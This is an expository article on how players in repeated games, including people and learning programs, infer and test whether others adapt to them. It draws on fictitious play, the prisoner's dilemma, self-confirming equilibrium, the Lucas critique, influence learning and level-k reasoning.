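# Inferring other players' strategies when they adapt to you

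## Why a model of a fixed opponent goes wrong

Opponent modelling means estimating another player's strategy, goals or way of learning from what that player does. The "opponent" may also be a partner. Economists do it when they predict how firms or taxpayers will behave, and designers of learning software do it when their programs must play with or against other programs and people. An observer usually makes the estimate in order to act on it, but the action changes what the other player sees and earns. The other player may then behave differently, so using a correct estimate can make it wrong.

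Many methods assume that your actions don't affect the other player's, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the chance of rain. But if you cut your price, a competitor may well change theirs.

### The basic concepts

*Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2005) defines a repeated game as the indefinite repetition of a single "stage game" between the same players. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists the observer's points first.

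| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Observer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Observer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy, or policy, is a rule for what a player does after each possible history of play. Examples are "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In a single round, defection is the best response to both cooperation (earning 5 rather than 3) and defection (earning 1 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The only Nash equilibrium of the single round is therefore mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Repetition adds equilibria. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and neither can gain by switching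 strategies if there is no known last round and both care enough about later rounds.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write an opponent model as a function that takes the available data, such as the history of play, and returns an estimate of the other players' policies. The simplest such function counts the other player's past moves. Fictitious play, a rule that George Brown introduced in 1951, takes the frequencies of those moves as the probabilities of the next move and plays a best response. A player who starts with a weight of 1 on each move and then sees six cooperations and two defections has weights of 7 and 3, and expects cooperation with probability 70%.

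In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out that this rule is correct Bayesian reasoning for someone who believes that the other player's moves are independent draws from one unknown distribution that never changes. That belief is false if both players use the rule, because each is adjusting to the other. In an example they take from earlier work by Fudenberg and Kreps, two players choose A or B, and each earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Both begin with a weight of 1 on A and about 1.41 on B, so each expects B and plays A. The weights become 2 and 1.41, so each now expects A and plays B, and they continue to switch together forever. Each player's estimate approaches the true long-run frequency of the other's moves, which is one half. But their choices match in every round, so both always earn 0, whereas tossing coins would have earned each of them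 half a point per round on average. Fudenberg and Levine do not expect real people to keep assuming a fixed opponent when the assumption fails this plainly. A more sophisticated rule would detect the alternation, though every learning rule fails to predict some players.

### Twenty rounds of cooperation

The failure is harder to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players have cooperated for 20 rounds, ten rounds remain, and the observer is considering defecting. Based on the count of past moves, the other player cooperates with probability 100%. Against such a player, defecting for all ten rounds would earn 50 points and cooperating would earn 30.

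Now suppose that the other player has been using tit-for-tat all along. The observer's first defection earns 5. From then on it meets defection, so the other nine rounds earn 1 each and the total is 14. Continued cooperation would have earned 30. (An observer who knows which round is the last can do slightly better by cooperating nine times and defecting at the end, for 32, but only an observer who knows that the other player responds would think of waiting.)

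More data would not have helped. If the other player cooperates with some fixed probability p, defecting earns 1 + 4p a round on average and cooperating earns 3p. Defecting earns 1 + p more whatever p is, so a better estimate of p from a longer record would not change the choice. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, use nearly the same payoffs to show that any method that considers only stationary opponents, meaning players whose move probabilities stay the same, must always defect. Against tit-for-tat, such a method earns 1 a round, while constant cooperation would earn 3. Always defecting is also the only way to achieve zero regret in the traditional sense, which takes the other player's actual moves as given. Policy regret corrects for this by counting how the other player would have responded to the alternative.

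The 20 rounds also provide no evidence about how the opponent would respond to defection. An unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player both cooperate with certainty for as long as the observer does, so the record is equally probable under either strategy. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many such rounds are observed, and the decision depends on the observer's prior. If the observer assigns probability q to tit-for-tat and 1 − q to unconditional cooperation, ten rounds of defection have an expected payoff of 50 − 36q, which is less than the 30 from cooperating when q exceeds 5/9.

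The "grim" strategy cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects forever. Powers and Shoham observe that no learning strategy can earn the most possible against both a grim player and an unconditional cooperator. The learner would have to defect at least once to tell them apart, which would end any chance of lasting cooperation with the grim player.

### A good forecast and a bad decision

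Suppose the observer defects from round 21 onwards. The table shows two versions of the fixed-opponent model, the plain count and one that discounts old observations. In the second, each new estimate is the average of the previous estimate and the latest move, a simple case of the exponential weighting that Fudenberg and Levine describe in their review.

| Round | Tit-for-tat player's move | Observer's points | Forecast of cooperation, plain count | Forecast of cooperation, discounted count |
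|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | cooperate | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 22 | defect | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 23 | defect | 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 24 | defect | 1 | 91% | 25% |
| 25 | defect | 1 | 88% | 13% |
| 30 | defect | 1 | 72% | 0.4% |

The plain count adjusts slowly, and after eight defections in a row it still puts the chance of cooperation at 72%. The discounted count is badly wrong once, in round 22, and its forecasts soon become very accurate. Yet an observer who relies on it keeps defecting and earning 1 point a round, because defection is the best response to a player who defects. Cooperating once would lose the observer 1 point and bring the tit-for-tat player back to cooperation in the next round.

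Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about the situations that actually come up. Beliefs about situations that never come up may be false, because the players observe nothing that contradicts them. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) describes players who correctly forecast what their opponents will do but may be mistaken about how those opponents would respond to a deviation. Similarly, an observer who has concluded "this player always defects" may correctly predict the player's defections but be wrong about how the player would respond if the observer acted differently.

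Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, but one between two players who would defect whatever the other did. The observer faces a different kind of opponent and loses 2 points a round by not knowing it. The concept of self-confirming equilibrium is therefore still useful here, even though, as Fudenberg and Levine note in their review, every outcome that its basic kind produces in a two-player game is also produced by some Nash equilibrium.

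Laboratory data suggest that people lose money through such ignorance too. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, distinguish between losses that players could recognise from their own experience and losses that they could discover only by trying another action. The proposers' unrecognised losses were three to five times as large as the losses responders knowingly took by rejecting ungenerous offers. Subjects typically play only about ten times, which gives them little reason to experiment, so the figures show how much money ignorance loses them in short play but provide little evidence of how long it lasts.

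### The missing term

Let a stand for the observer's strategy, b for the other player's, and V(a, b) for the observer's payoff. If b depends on a, the effect of a small change in a is

dV/da = ∂V/∂a + (∂V/∂b)(db/da)

The term ∂V/∂a is the direct effect, which is the value of the change if the other player carries on as before. The product (∂V/∂b)(db/da) is the second-order effect, which comes through the change in the other player's behaviour. A fixed-opponent model sets db/da to zero, so it leaves out the second-order effect.

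In the prisoner's dilemma, let a be the probability that the observer cooperates in each round and b the probability that the other player does. The observer's average payoff is V = 1 − a + 4b − ab. The direct effect of cooperating more is ∂V/∂a = −1 − b, which is always negative and is the usual reason to defect. The effect of the other player cooperating more is ∂V/∂b = 4 − a. Over a long game, a tit-for-tat player cooperates as often as the observer does, so db/da = 1. When both players always cooperate, the direct effect is −2 and the effect through the other player's response is +3, for a total of +1. A model of a fixed opponent includes only the direct effect, so it gets the sign wrong.

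The answer depends on how often the other player retaliates, not only on whether they do. Suppose they answer a defection with a defection only with probability r. At full cooperation the total becomes −2 + 3r, which is positive when r is above 2/3. If they overlook more than a third of all defections, a player gains from an occasional defection, and the fixed-opponent model points in the right direction.

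The missing term can matter even at a Nash equilibrium, where the direct effect of a small change is zero. Suppose the observer and a rival are firms with no costs that produce a and b units and sell at a price of 12 − a − b. Their best responses are a = (12 − b)/2 and b = (12 − a)/2, so in equilibrium both produce 4 and earn 16. If the rival will adjust to the observer's output, it cuts back by half a unit for every extra unit the observer produces. At the equilibrium ∂V/∂b is −4, so the second-order effect is (−4)(−½) = +2 and the observer should produce more. If the observer produces 6, the rival produces 3, the price is 3, and the observer earns 18. Fudenberg and Levine's review cites a related 1999 result of Levine's, in which moderately patient players move away from Nash equilibrium as they come to recognise the value of commitment.

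The hard part is estimating db/da, because the record of a single steady course of play does not contain it. In 2005, 't Hoen and colleagues tried to estimate it during play. They argued that a learner who models only the opponent's current behaviour will try to exploit a cooperating opponent and end up in mutual defection. Their program also kept a running estimate of how its own moves changed the opponent's policy, and two copies of it learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and to answer defection with defection. Leaving out this influence is still common. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the training of learning agents as typically myopic, with each agent improving its own policy without considering how its actions will influence what the others learn.

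### How the other player comes to change

The symbol db/da covers several different mechanisms. The simplest is a fixed conditional rule such as tit-for-tat. The other player's moves change because the rule takes the observer's moves as an input, but the strategy stays the same. An observer can learn such a rule by counting the other player's moves separately after each recent history. In the prisoner's dilemma, there are four possible histories if the rule depends only on the last round and 1,024 if it depends on the last five. This is why Powers and Shoham's algorithm, which is built on this principle, needs a period of exploration that grows exponentially with the length of the other player's memory.

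Rules roughly like this also describe some current AI systems. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) fitted update equations to the play of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Two of the inputs are how far the opponent's action rose above the cooperative level and how far it fell below. Against such players, forecasting the next move is not enough. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that myopic reasoning should generally fail to sustain equilibria that depend on later payoffs, whereas agents that infer the opponent's strategy and evaluate whole plans for the rest of the game should succeed.

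A learner's rule changes as it gains experience. Powers and Shoham illustrate this with a game in which the observer chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the observer more than Up whatever the other player does. But a player who learns to expect Down will choose Left, and the observer gets 2. If the observer keeps playing Up, the other player learns to choose Right, and the observer gets 3. Suppose the other player uses fictitious play and has seen 20 rounds of Down. Right becomes the better choice for that player once Up makes up more than a third of the record, which takes 11 rounds of Up. Compared with staying on Down, the observer loses a point in each of those rounds and gains one in each later round of Up, so the observer comes out ahead by switching if more than 22 rounds remain. A model that treats the other player's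 strategy as fixed would include the early losses but not the later gains.

A player who reasons deliberately about the observer's inference is harder to deal with, because that player can change strategy before the observer has done anything. A cooperating partner who knows that the observer counts moves, and knows what the observer will conclude from 20 cooperations, can foresee the observer's defection in round 21 and defect in round 20. The observer might foresee that and defect in round 19. Lin and colleagues treat this regress of guesses about guesses as a separate problem from what they call policy drift, in which learning keeps altering the policies that generate the data. Fresher data help against drift, but a player who anticipates the observer's conclusion can act on it before any fresh data exist.

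### Three meanings of "second-order"

"Second-order" has different meanings in these discussions. A second-order effect is the indirect consequence just described. A second-order belief is a player's belief about what another player believes about them, such as the partner's idea of what the observer will conclude. Either can occur without the other. For example, a tit-for-tat player produces large second-order effects but need not hold any beliefs.

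In mathematics the phrase refers to second derivatives, which matter here because they govern the direction in which a best response moves. According to a 2022 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on industrial organisation, best responses generally slope upwards when the cross derivative of profit with respect to the two players' actions is positive, and downwards when it is negative. For the two firms above, that derivative is −1, so a rival who adjusts will cut output when the observer expands. The second derivative helps to determine db/da, but it is a different quantity from the second-order effect, which was +2 in that example. The second-order effect can also be too large to ignore, unlike the small second-order terms often dropped from an approximation. In the prisoner's dilemma it was larger than the direct effect.

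### The Lucas critique

Macroeconomists ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Governments used statistical models of how consumers and firms behave to simulate the results of untried policies. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such simulations could provide no useful information about the actual consequences. The equations in the models describe people's decision rules, and those rules depend on the policy that people expect. A change of policy therefore acts both directly and by altering the behaviour that the equations describe, as in the formula for dV/da. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run, but argued that good forecasts under the old policy are no evidence about behaviour under a new one.

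The error can be large. An investment tax credit gives firms a reason to invest now if they expect it to be temporary, but not if they expect it to be permanent. By Lucas's rough calculation, a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one has about four and a half times the effect predicted by a model that assumes the credit is permanent.

Fudenberg and Levine illustrate the Lucas critique with a game between a peasant and a dictator. The peasant can eat the seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and grow 4 units. The dictator takes all 4 units in wartime and 1 unit otherwise, and war occurs half the time. Planting leaves the peasant with 1.5 on average, so the peasant plants, and the dictator collects an average of 2.5. An econometrician studying the records finds that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes bring in 1, and recommends always taxing at the high rate. Once the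 peasant learns of the new policy, the peasant stops planting and revenue falls to zero.

The dictator at least discovers that mistake when the revenue disappears. Fudenberg and Levine contrast it with the self-confirming kind. In another of their examples, a government keeps redistribution high because it believes that lowering it would not increase investment. The belief is false, but the government never finds out because it never tries lower redistribution. The observer in the prisoner's dilemma first made a Lucas mistake by expecting 50 points from defection, and discovered the error in round 22. The observer then came to believe that the other player always defects. This mistake was self-confirming, because no later round could disprove the belief while the observer kept defecting. In Fudenberg and Levine's calculations, the self-confirming kind does more harm when decision-makers are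 impatient, but patient ones can lose more from the Lucas kind.

### When a fixed-opponent model is good enough

The second-order effect is the product of how much the other player responds and how much that response matters to the observer, so it is zero if either is zero. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) tested language models against fixed opponents, which chose action A with probability 0.28 or 0.63, depending on their type, whatever the model did. Counting the opponent's actions is the right approach there, and each A multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.63 type by 2.25.

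The standard justification for ignoring one's own influence on other players is that the population is large and anonymous. If a player meets a new stranger each round and is unlikely to meet that stranger again for a long time, or anyone who has played the stranger since, the player gains nothing by giving up points today to change someone's future behaviour. Fudenberg and Levine give this as the usual defence of fictitious play. Powers and Shoham likewise consider ignoring one's influence quite justified when there are many players, but a serious liability when a few players meet repeatedly.

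A fixed-opponent model is safe in a one-off encounter for a similar reason, if the two players move at the same time and nobody who matters later is watching. The other player's choice may depend on what they expect the observer to do, but it cannot depend on what the observer then does. If the other player moves second, or learns the observer's plan beforehand as the peasant did, a single encounter is enough for the model to fail.

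It is less clear that a fixed-opponent model goes wrong when the other player adapts slowly. Suppose the observer starts defecting with H rounds left, and the other player cooperates for the first n of those rounds and then defects for good. Defecting throughout earns H + 4n and cooperating earns 3H, so defecting earns more if n is more than half of H. With ten rounds left, the other player would have to keep cooperating for more than five. The same model of the same opponent can therefore be adequate over a short horizon and badly wrong over a long one. Lucas called the hope that people would adapt slowly false and misleading. Some policy changes alter behaviour at once. For example, when the government announces that a tax surcharge is temporary, people spend a larger share of their remaining income. Where behaviour changes slowly, the resulting harm should still be counted, though policymakers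 rarely count it. Lucas noted that the models of the period had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way but had missed the adverse shift in behaviour to which it led.

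## Testing whether, and how, the other player responds to you

If both players cooperate for twenty rounds, the observer can't tell whether the partner is playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally. To distinguish the two, the observer has to deliberately vary their own moves and check whether the partner's later moves depend on them. The observer then compares a model of the partner that includes this dependence with one that doesn't, and checks whether including it improves the predictions enough to justify the extra complexity.

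### Varying one's own moves

Suppose the game continues for another 40 rounds. Before each round the observer tosses two coins and defects if both land heads, which happens ten times. The partner cooperates in the next round after 27 of the observer's 30 cooperations, but after only 3 of the 10 defections.

A fixed-opponent model gives the partner a single probability of cooperating, here 30/40 or 75%. A model of a responsive player has two probabilities, 90% after cooperation and 30% after defection. The second model always fits the record at least as well, because it has more freedom, so a fair comparison needs a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

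BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of observations and L is the probability that the model gives to the whole record. Lower scores are better. The fixed model scores 48.7 and the responsive one 39.1, which is a clear win for dependence. Had the partner cooperated after 8 of the 10 defections, the fixed model would have won by about 3 points, although the partner would still have cooperated a little less often after a defection.

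Detecting a response takes fewer rounds than measuring it. The partner's cooperation drops by 60 percentage points after a defection, with a standard error of about 15 points, so the observer knows that the partner responds. But the plausible range for the drop is about 30 to 90 points. By the earlier calculation, an occasional defection stops being worthwhile once the partner retaliates about two-thirds of the time. That threshold falls within the range, so the observer can't yet tell whether to defect occasionally.

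The coins matter because the record can mislead if the observer's moves vary for other reasons. Suppose the partner ignores the observer and repeats their own last move 90% of the time, while the observer plays tit-for-tat. Each of the observer's moves then copies the partner's move from the round before. The partner will cooperate after 82% of the observer's cooperations (0.9² + 0.1²) and after 18% of the observer's defections, so the partner looks highly responsive even though only the observer is responding. Adding the partner's own previous move to both models would correct this error, but coin tosses also protect against causes the observer hasn't thought of.

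A player's response may depend on several past rounds, in which case the test must include more than the last move. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, simulated learners of increasing sophistication against an opponent who moved at random, which is equivalent to the coin-toss test. They then predicted each learner's choices from a weighted sum of both players' past moves. This method predicted 86% of the simplest learner's choices and 72% of the most sophisticated learner's. Accuracy was lower for the sophisticated learners because they also updated their estimates of what kind of opponent they faced, which a fixed set of weights can't capture.

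### What a probe costs

With ten rounds left and probability q that the partner plays tit-for-tat rather than cooperating unconditionally, steady cooperation earned 30 points and steady defection earned 50 − 36q on average. The observer could instead defect once, cooperate in the next round while watching the response, and then defect for the last eight rounds if the partner cooperated or cooperate if it defected. This probe earns 5 + 3 + 8 × 5 = 48 against an unconditional cooperator and 5 + 0 + 8 × 3 = 29 against tit-for-tat, for an average of 48 − 19q. It earns more on average than either steady plan for any q between about 0.12 and 0.95. When q is 5/9, for example, the probe averages 37.4 and both steady plans average 30.

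This works because tit-for-tat forgives. If the retaliating partner plays grim instead, the probe earns 5 + 0 + 8 = 13, one point less than defecting throughout. An observer rarely knows beforehand whether a partner forgives, so the payoff from probing is uncertain.

Where choices are continuous, smaller probes spread the observer's losses over more rounds without reducing the total loss for a given precision. In the example of the two firms that each produced 4 units and earned 16, an observer who produces 4 + e earns 16 − e² if the rival stays at 4, so a small probe loses very little. But it also provokes a small response, which is harder to distinguish from the rival's ordinary fluctuations. Suppose those fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the observer wants to estimate the rival's response per unit of output to within a standard error of 0.1. Random probes of half a unit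 up or down take 100 rounds and lose 25 points in total, while probes of a quarter of a unit take 400 rounds and lose the same amount.

### Influence learning

So far, we have assumed that the other player responds out of habit, with one probability of cooperating after you cooperate and another after you defect. A player who learns responds according to a belief about what you will do, which carries over from round to round. *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans* (Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty, 2008) proposes a model of a player who accounts for how their own moves change that belief. *Model-Based Decision Making in the Human Brain* (Hampton, 2007) gives the equations for the "inspection game". The table shows the payoffs in cents, with the employee's first.

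| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works | 50, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Employee shirks | 0, 25 | 50, 0 |

The employee wants to work only when the employer inspects, and the employer wants to inspect only when the employee shirks. Let q be the employee's estimate of the probability that the employer will not inspect. A version of fictitious play that gradually forgets old rounds updates it as follows:

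new q = q + η(Q − q)

Q is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if they did, and η sets the speed of learning. Influence learning adds a term:

new q = q + η(Q − q) + κ(P − p)

P is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if they shirked. The quantity p is a second-order belief, the employee's estimate of the probability the employer gave to the employee working. If the employee works when the employer thought they might shirk, the employer becomes more confident that they will work and less likely to inspect next time, so the employee adds the term. An employer forecasting the employee subtracts the corresponding term, because skipping an inspection makes shirking more attractive.

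Suppose the employee estimates the probability of no inspection at q = 0.5 and thinks the employer expected work with probability 0.5. Let η = 0.3 and κ = 0.1. If the employee works and the employer inspects, the frequency update gives 0.5 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.35. The influence term adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, for an estimate of 0.40. Both estimates are below one half, so the employee should work again under either model. The models recommend different moves if q starts at 0.25 and the employee works without an inspection. The frequency update then gives 0.475, which still favours working, while influence learning gives 0.525, which favours shirking. An influence learner therefore tends to alternate, first working to reassure the employer and then shirking.

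Hampton derives the added term by assuming that the employer uses fictitious play. Working shifts the employer's belief in proportion to the surprise P − p, and that shift changes the employer's behaviour in proportion to 5βq(1 − q), where β measures how closely the employer's choices follow the payoffs (in units of 25 cents). The influence is strongest when the employer is undecided and close to zero when the employer is nearly certain to do one thing. The added term estimates the response db/da.

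The full model also infers p from the employer's behaviour instead of assuming a value. An employer who is equally likely to inspect or not must think that the employee works with probability 1/5, because the two choices then have the same expected payoff. The formula in the thesis has 4/5 here, but the payoffs give 1/5. Working is then a bigger surprise, so with β = 1, the influence term in the example becomes 0.1 × 5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.10, and the estimate is 0.45 instead of 0.40.

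### How well the model fits people

Hampton tested the model on 30 people who played each other in pairs, after dropping one other pair for colluding. Each model was fitted to the first 70 rounds and tested on the last 30. Influence learning predicted the test rounds slightly better than fictitious play or reinforcement learning, in which players repeat whatever has been rewarded. Its average log-likelihood per choice was −0.674, against −0.685 and −0.687 for the other two and −0.693 for guessing. The best model therefore gave the choices people made a typical probability of 51%. Low accuracy is unsurprising because people competing in this game have good reason to be unpredictable, but it makes the models hard to tell apart.

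In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026), 122 people, 49 of them with brain lesions, each played 150 rounds as the employee. The researchers combined each of four learning models with a model of response times and calculated an average BIC for each combination.

| Model | What the employee tracks | Mean BIC |
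|---|---|---|
| Influence learning | The employer's moves and the effect of the employee's own moves on the employer's belief | 306.28 |
| Reinforcement learning | Which of the employee's own choices have paid | 307.42 |
| Fictitious play | The employer's moves | 308.37 |
| Simple influence | Both players' moves in the last round only | 311.27 |

Influence learning ranked first, but for a typical participant the odds favoring it over reinforcement learning were only about 1.8 to 1. Small leads add up across 122 people if most of them lean the same way, but averages alone can't show whether they do. Among the 16 patients with lesions outside the medial prefrontal cortex, fictitious play did slightly better than influence learning.

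Participants with a larger influence weight κ earned more, with a correlation of 0.52. The employer in this experiment was an algorithm designed to respond to participants, though none reported suspecting that it was one. The algorithm also used influence learning, with the weights of 0.3 and 0.1 from the example above, which came from the average play of people in an earlier study. The correlation therefore shows that players who allow for their influence earn more against an opponent who can be influenced, but it is much weaker evidence of how common such opponents are.

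The brain studies give some separate evidence that people do these calculations. Hill and colleagues (2017), in *A causal account of the brain network computations underlying strategic social behavior*, used magnetic stimulation to disrupt an area at the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes and found weaker signs of such reasoning in people's play. In the 2026 experiment, damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, where Hampton and colleagues had found activity that followed the model, did not lower the influence weight. The patients decided more slowly but earned as much as the others.

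### Estimating the level of reasoning

In this form of influence learning, the employee accounts for the employer's learning, but not for the possibility that the employer accounts for the employee's learning. This is one step of reasoning, and the number of such steps is a player's level of reasoning.

In level-k models, a level-0 player does not reason about others, and a player at each higher level best responds to the level just below. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. In cognitive hierarchy models, players instead expect a mixture of all lower levels. A level-2 player who expects equal numbers of level-0 and level-1 players predicts an average of about 42 and picks 28. Devaine and colleagues cite experiments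 with such games in which only about a fifth of people go beyond two steps of reasoning.

These models describe a single decision. Over many rounds, a player can also learn how deeply the other one reasons. The k-ToM learner of Devaine and colleagues does this with Bayes' rule ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others). A 0-ToM player tracks how often the other makes each move and allows for that frequency to drift. A 1-ToM player assumes that the other is a 0-ToM player. She estimates from their moves how fast they learn and how erratically they choose, works out what such a player would currently believe about her, and uses that to predict their next move. A 2-ToM player considers both 0-ToM and 1-ToM opponents, keeps a probability for each type, and updates her estimates about each type in proportion to its probability. The levels can continue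 upwards, but unlimited nesting causes problems that a later section discusses. Researchers have also used k-ToM players as opponents for language models.

CHASE, short for Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment, is a more recent model from Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*. It starts from people's habit of repeating their recent moves. An opponent can exploit this habit in rock-paper-scissors, but could not exploit perfectly random play. Suppose both players have recently favoured rock. A level-0 opponent plays rock again. A level-1 opponent expects the observer to repeat rock, so plays paper. A level-2 opponent expects the observer to play paper to beat the opponent's habitual rock, so plays scissors.

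Each move is therefore evidence about the opponent's level. Suppose the observer starts out thinking the three levels are equally likely, and that players make the move their level predicts 80% of the time and each of the other two moves 10% of the time. If the opponent plays paper, Bayes' rule raises the probability of level 1 to 80% and lowers the others to 10% each. As long as the habits last, the observer should then expect paper with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 66%, and play scissors. CHASE repeats this update every round. It gives each person an upper limit on the levels they can handle and their own sensitivity to the evidence.

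Buergi and colleagues fitted CHASE to the choices of 553 people in nine versions of the game. They compared it with reinforcement learning, fictitious play, two hybrids of those, and a model called ToMk that also represents levels. The probability that CHASE described more people than any rival model was close to 1 over the whole sample and above 0.61 in every version. Many participants faced artificial opponents built from a simplified CHASE, which might favour CHASE, but it also clearly outperformed the other models when people played each other. Influence learning is not among the rival models whose equations the paper gives, so we cannot tell from this result whether it describes people better than CHASE does. Devaine and colleagues did include influence learning in their comparison, and found that k-ToM and similar models explained people's choices better.

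Buergi and colleagues tested whether people can identify an opponent's level by having 86 participants play artificial opponents that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for blocks of 40 rounds. More than 95% of the participants adapted to some extent, and about 80% adapted successfully to all three levels. Average scores were above chance at every level but fell as the opponent's level rose. Most participants (79%) had an estimated limit of level 3, just enough to beat a level-2 opponent. They never faced an opponent above level 2 in these games, so this estimate may reflect the design of the test as much as their ability.

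The two approaches number levels differently. A 0-ToM player already responds to the other's frequencies, which is level 1 in CHASE, so a 2-ToM player corresponds roughly to level 3. Devaine and colleagues found that 2-ToM was the most common type among people who thought they had a human opponent. The two studies therefore give similar estimates of how deeply most people reason in short repeated games, and both estimates are higher than those from single-decision experiments. Neither study shows how people cope when the opponent's level changes in response to their own. The artificial players in Buergi and colleagues' test responded to moves, but their level stayed fixed for the whole block.

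### Whether people look for a response at all

An observer can miss that another player is responding to them because they don't consider the possibility. Devaine and colleagues had 26 people play the same guessing game under two descriptions. In one, they played hide and seek and guessed where another player was hiding. In the other, they guessed which of two slot machines would win. Both versions used the same opponents: an algorithm that moved at random but favoured one option 65% of the time, and 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM players. Each game lasted 60 rounds.

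People finished a game with an average of 1.79 more right guesses than wrong ones when they played as seekers, and 1.28 fewer when they played as gamblers. The difference, about one and a half right guesses in 60, was small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). Seekers beat the simpler opponents and broke even against 2-ToM, while gamblers beat only the biased random opponent. Gamblers tended to go back to the option that had just won and to repeat their own last choice, habits that a 1-ToM player can learn to exploit, and they barely improved over the session. Seekers alternated more. Some people told the researchers that the hiders were reacting to them, whereas the slot machines seemed to follow complicated sequences fixed in advance.

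People always played the hide-and-seek games first, so fatigue might explain some of the difference. But they did equally well under both descriptions against the biased random opponent, which suggests that they were still paying attention. A stronger objection, which Devaine and colleagues accept, is that the gamblers might have done better if warned that the machines followed a hidden rule. The hide-and-seek players may have benefited from expecting their opponent to react, rather than from believing it was a person. Either way, the gamblers did not arrive at a hypothesis they had not started with, even after 60 rounds of poor results.

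### When the test gives the wrong answer

People also see responses that are not there. Frith and Frith (2010), in *The social brain*, note how readily we attribute intentions even to a shapeless object if it seems to move in response to us. Statistical tests can also detect false responses when both players follow a shared trend. If rising costs lead two firms to raise their prices, one may seem to follow the other even if neither looks at the other's prices. Random probes guard against this only if they are spread over the whole period. An observer who cooperates for the first half of a session and defects for the second cannot tell whether the partner changed in response or out of boredom. Testing for responses at many different delays after the observer's move also causes false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, an observer who checks 20 delays will find one "response" on average in a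 player who never responds.

Abrupt changes of strategy can hide a response. If a player copies the observer's last move for 20 rounds and then does the opposite for 20, the two responses cancel out when the rounds are pooled. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others* (Philippe, Janet and colleagues, 2024), participants tried to pick the same card as an artificial partner, which switched without notice between trying to match them and trying not to. The model that best fitted the 31 participants combined two influence learners, one assuming cooperation and the other competition, and gave more weight to whichever favoured one card more strongly. Participants' choices reflected how cooperative the partner had seemed in the previous two rounds, but the round before those had no clear effect. Relying on so few rounds helps people detect changes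 quickly, but makes it easy to mistake chance for a change.

Slow responders call instead for long blocks of the same move, with the order of the blocks randomized. An employer with a learning rate of 0.02 who thinks the employee works half the time will raise that estimate by only one percentage point after a single round of work, which no test of the next move could detect. Thirty rounds of work in a row would raise it to 73%. Some players do not react to isolated probes. For example, a player who retaliates only after two defections in a row looks like an unconditional cooperator to an observer who never defects twice in a row. Long blocks reveal both kinds of response, but they sacrifice more payoff and yield fewer comparisons. They also come closer to testing what the observer usually wants to know, which is how the other player would respond to a lasting change of policy. As with Lucas's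 temporary and permanent tax credits, people may react differently to a passing change.

Finally, different levels of reasoning can produce the same moves. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the opponent has favoured rock as before but the observer has favoured scissors. A level-0 opponent repeats rock, and a level-1 opponent plays rock to beat scissors. Seeing rock, however often, does not change the odds between the two levels. ToMk breaks such ties by crediting the lowest level that predicted the move, but this is a convention, not evidence for that level. The observer can distinguish the two by switching to rock for a while, because the level-1 opponent will then move to paper and the level-0 opponent will not. Switching moves cannot distinguish every pair of levels, however. With only three moves the cycle repeats, so apart from noise, a level-6 opponent always plays the same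 move as a level-0 one.

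## Inferring goals from players who respond to one another

Probing reveals how another player responds to moves the observer has tried, but not what that player would do under a new rule or at a price nobody has charged before. To predict that, the observer needs some idea of what the other player wants. In the inspection game, an employee who works while inspections are frequent will shirk once they stop, even though the employee's preferences haven't changed. If a player's goals stay the same when conditions change, an observer who knows those goals can work out the new behaviour. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, give this as a reason to estimate an opponent's goals as well as their policy, since a policy that was best under the old conditions may no longer be best under the new ones.

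Goals can also be much simpler than the behaviour they produce. If seven drivers each choose among four routes, there are 16,384 possible combinations, and learning how often each one occurs would take a very long record. A few weights on travel time and fuel might be enough to predict all of those frequencies.

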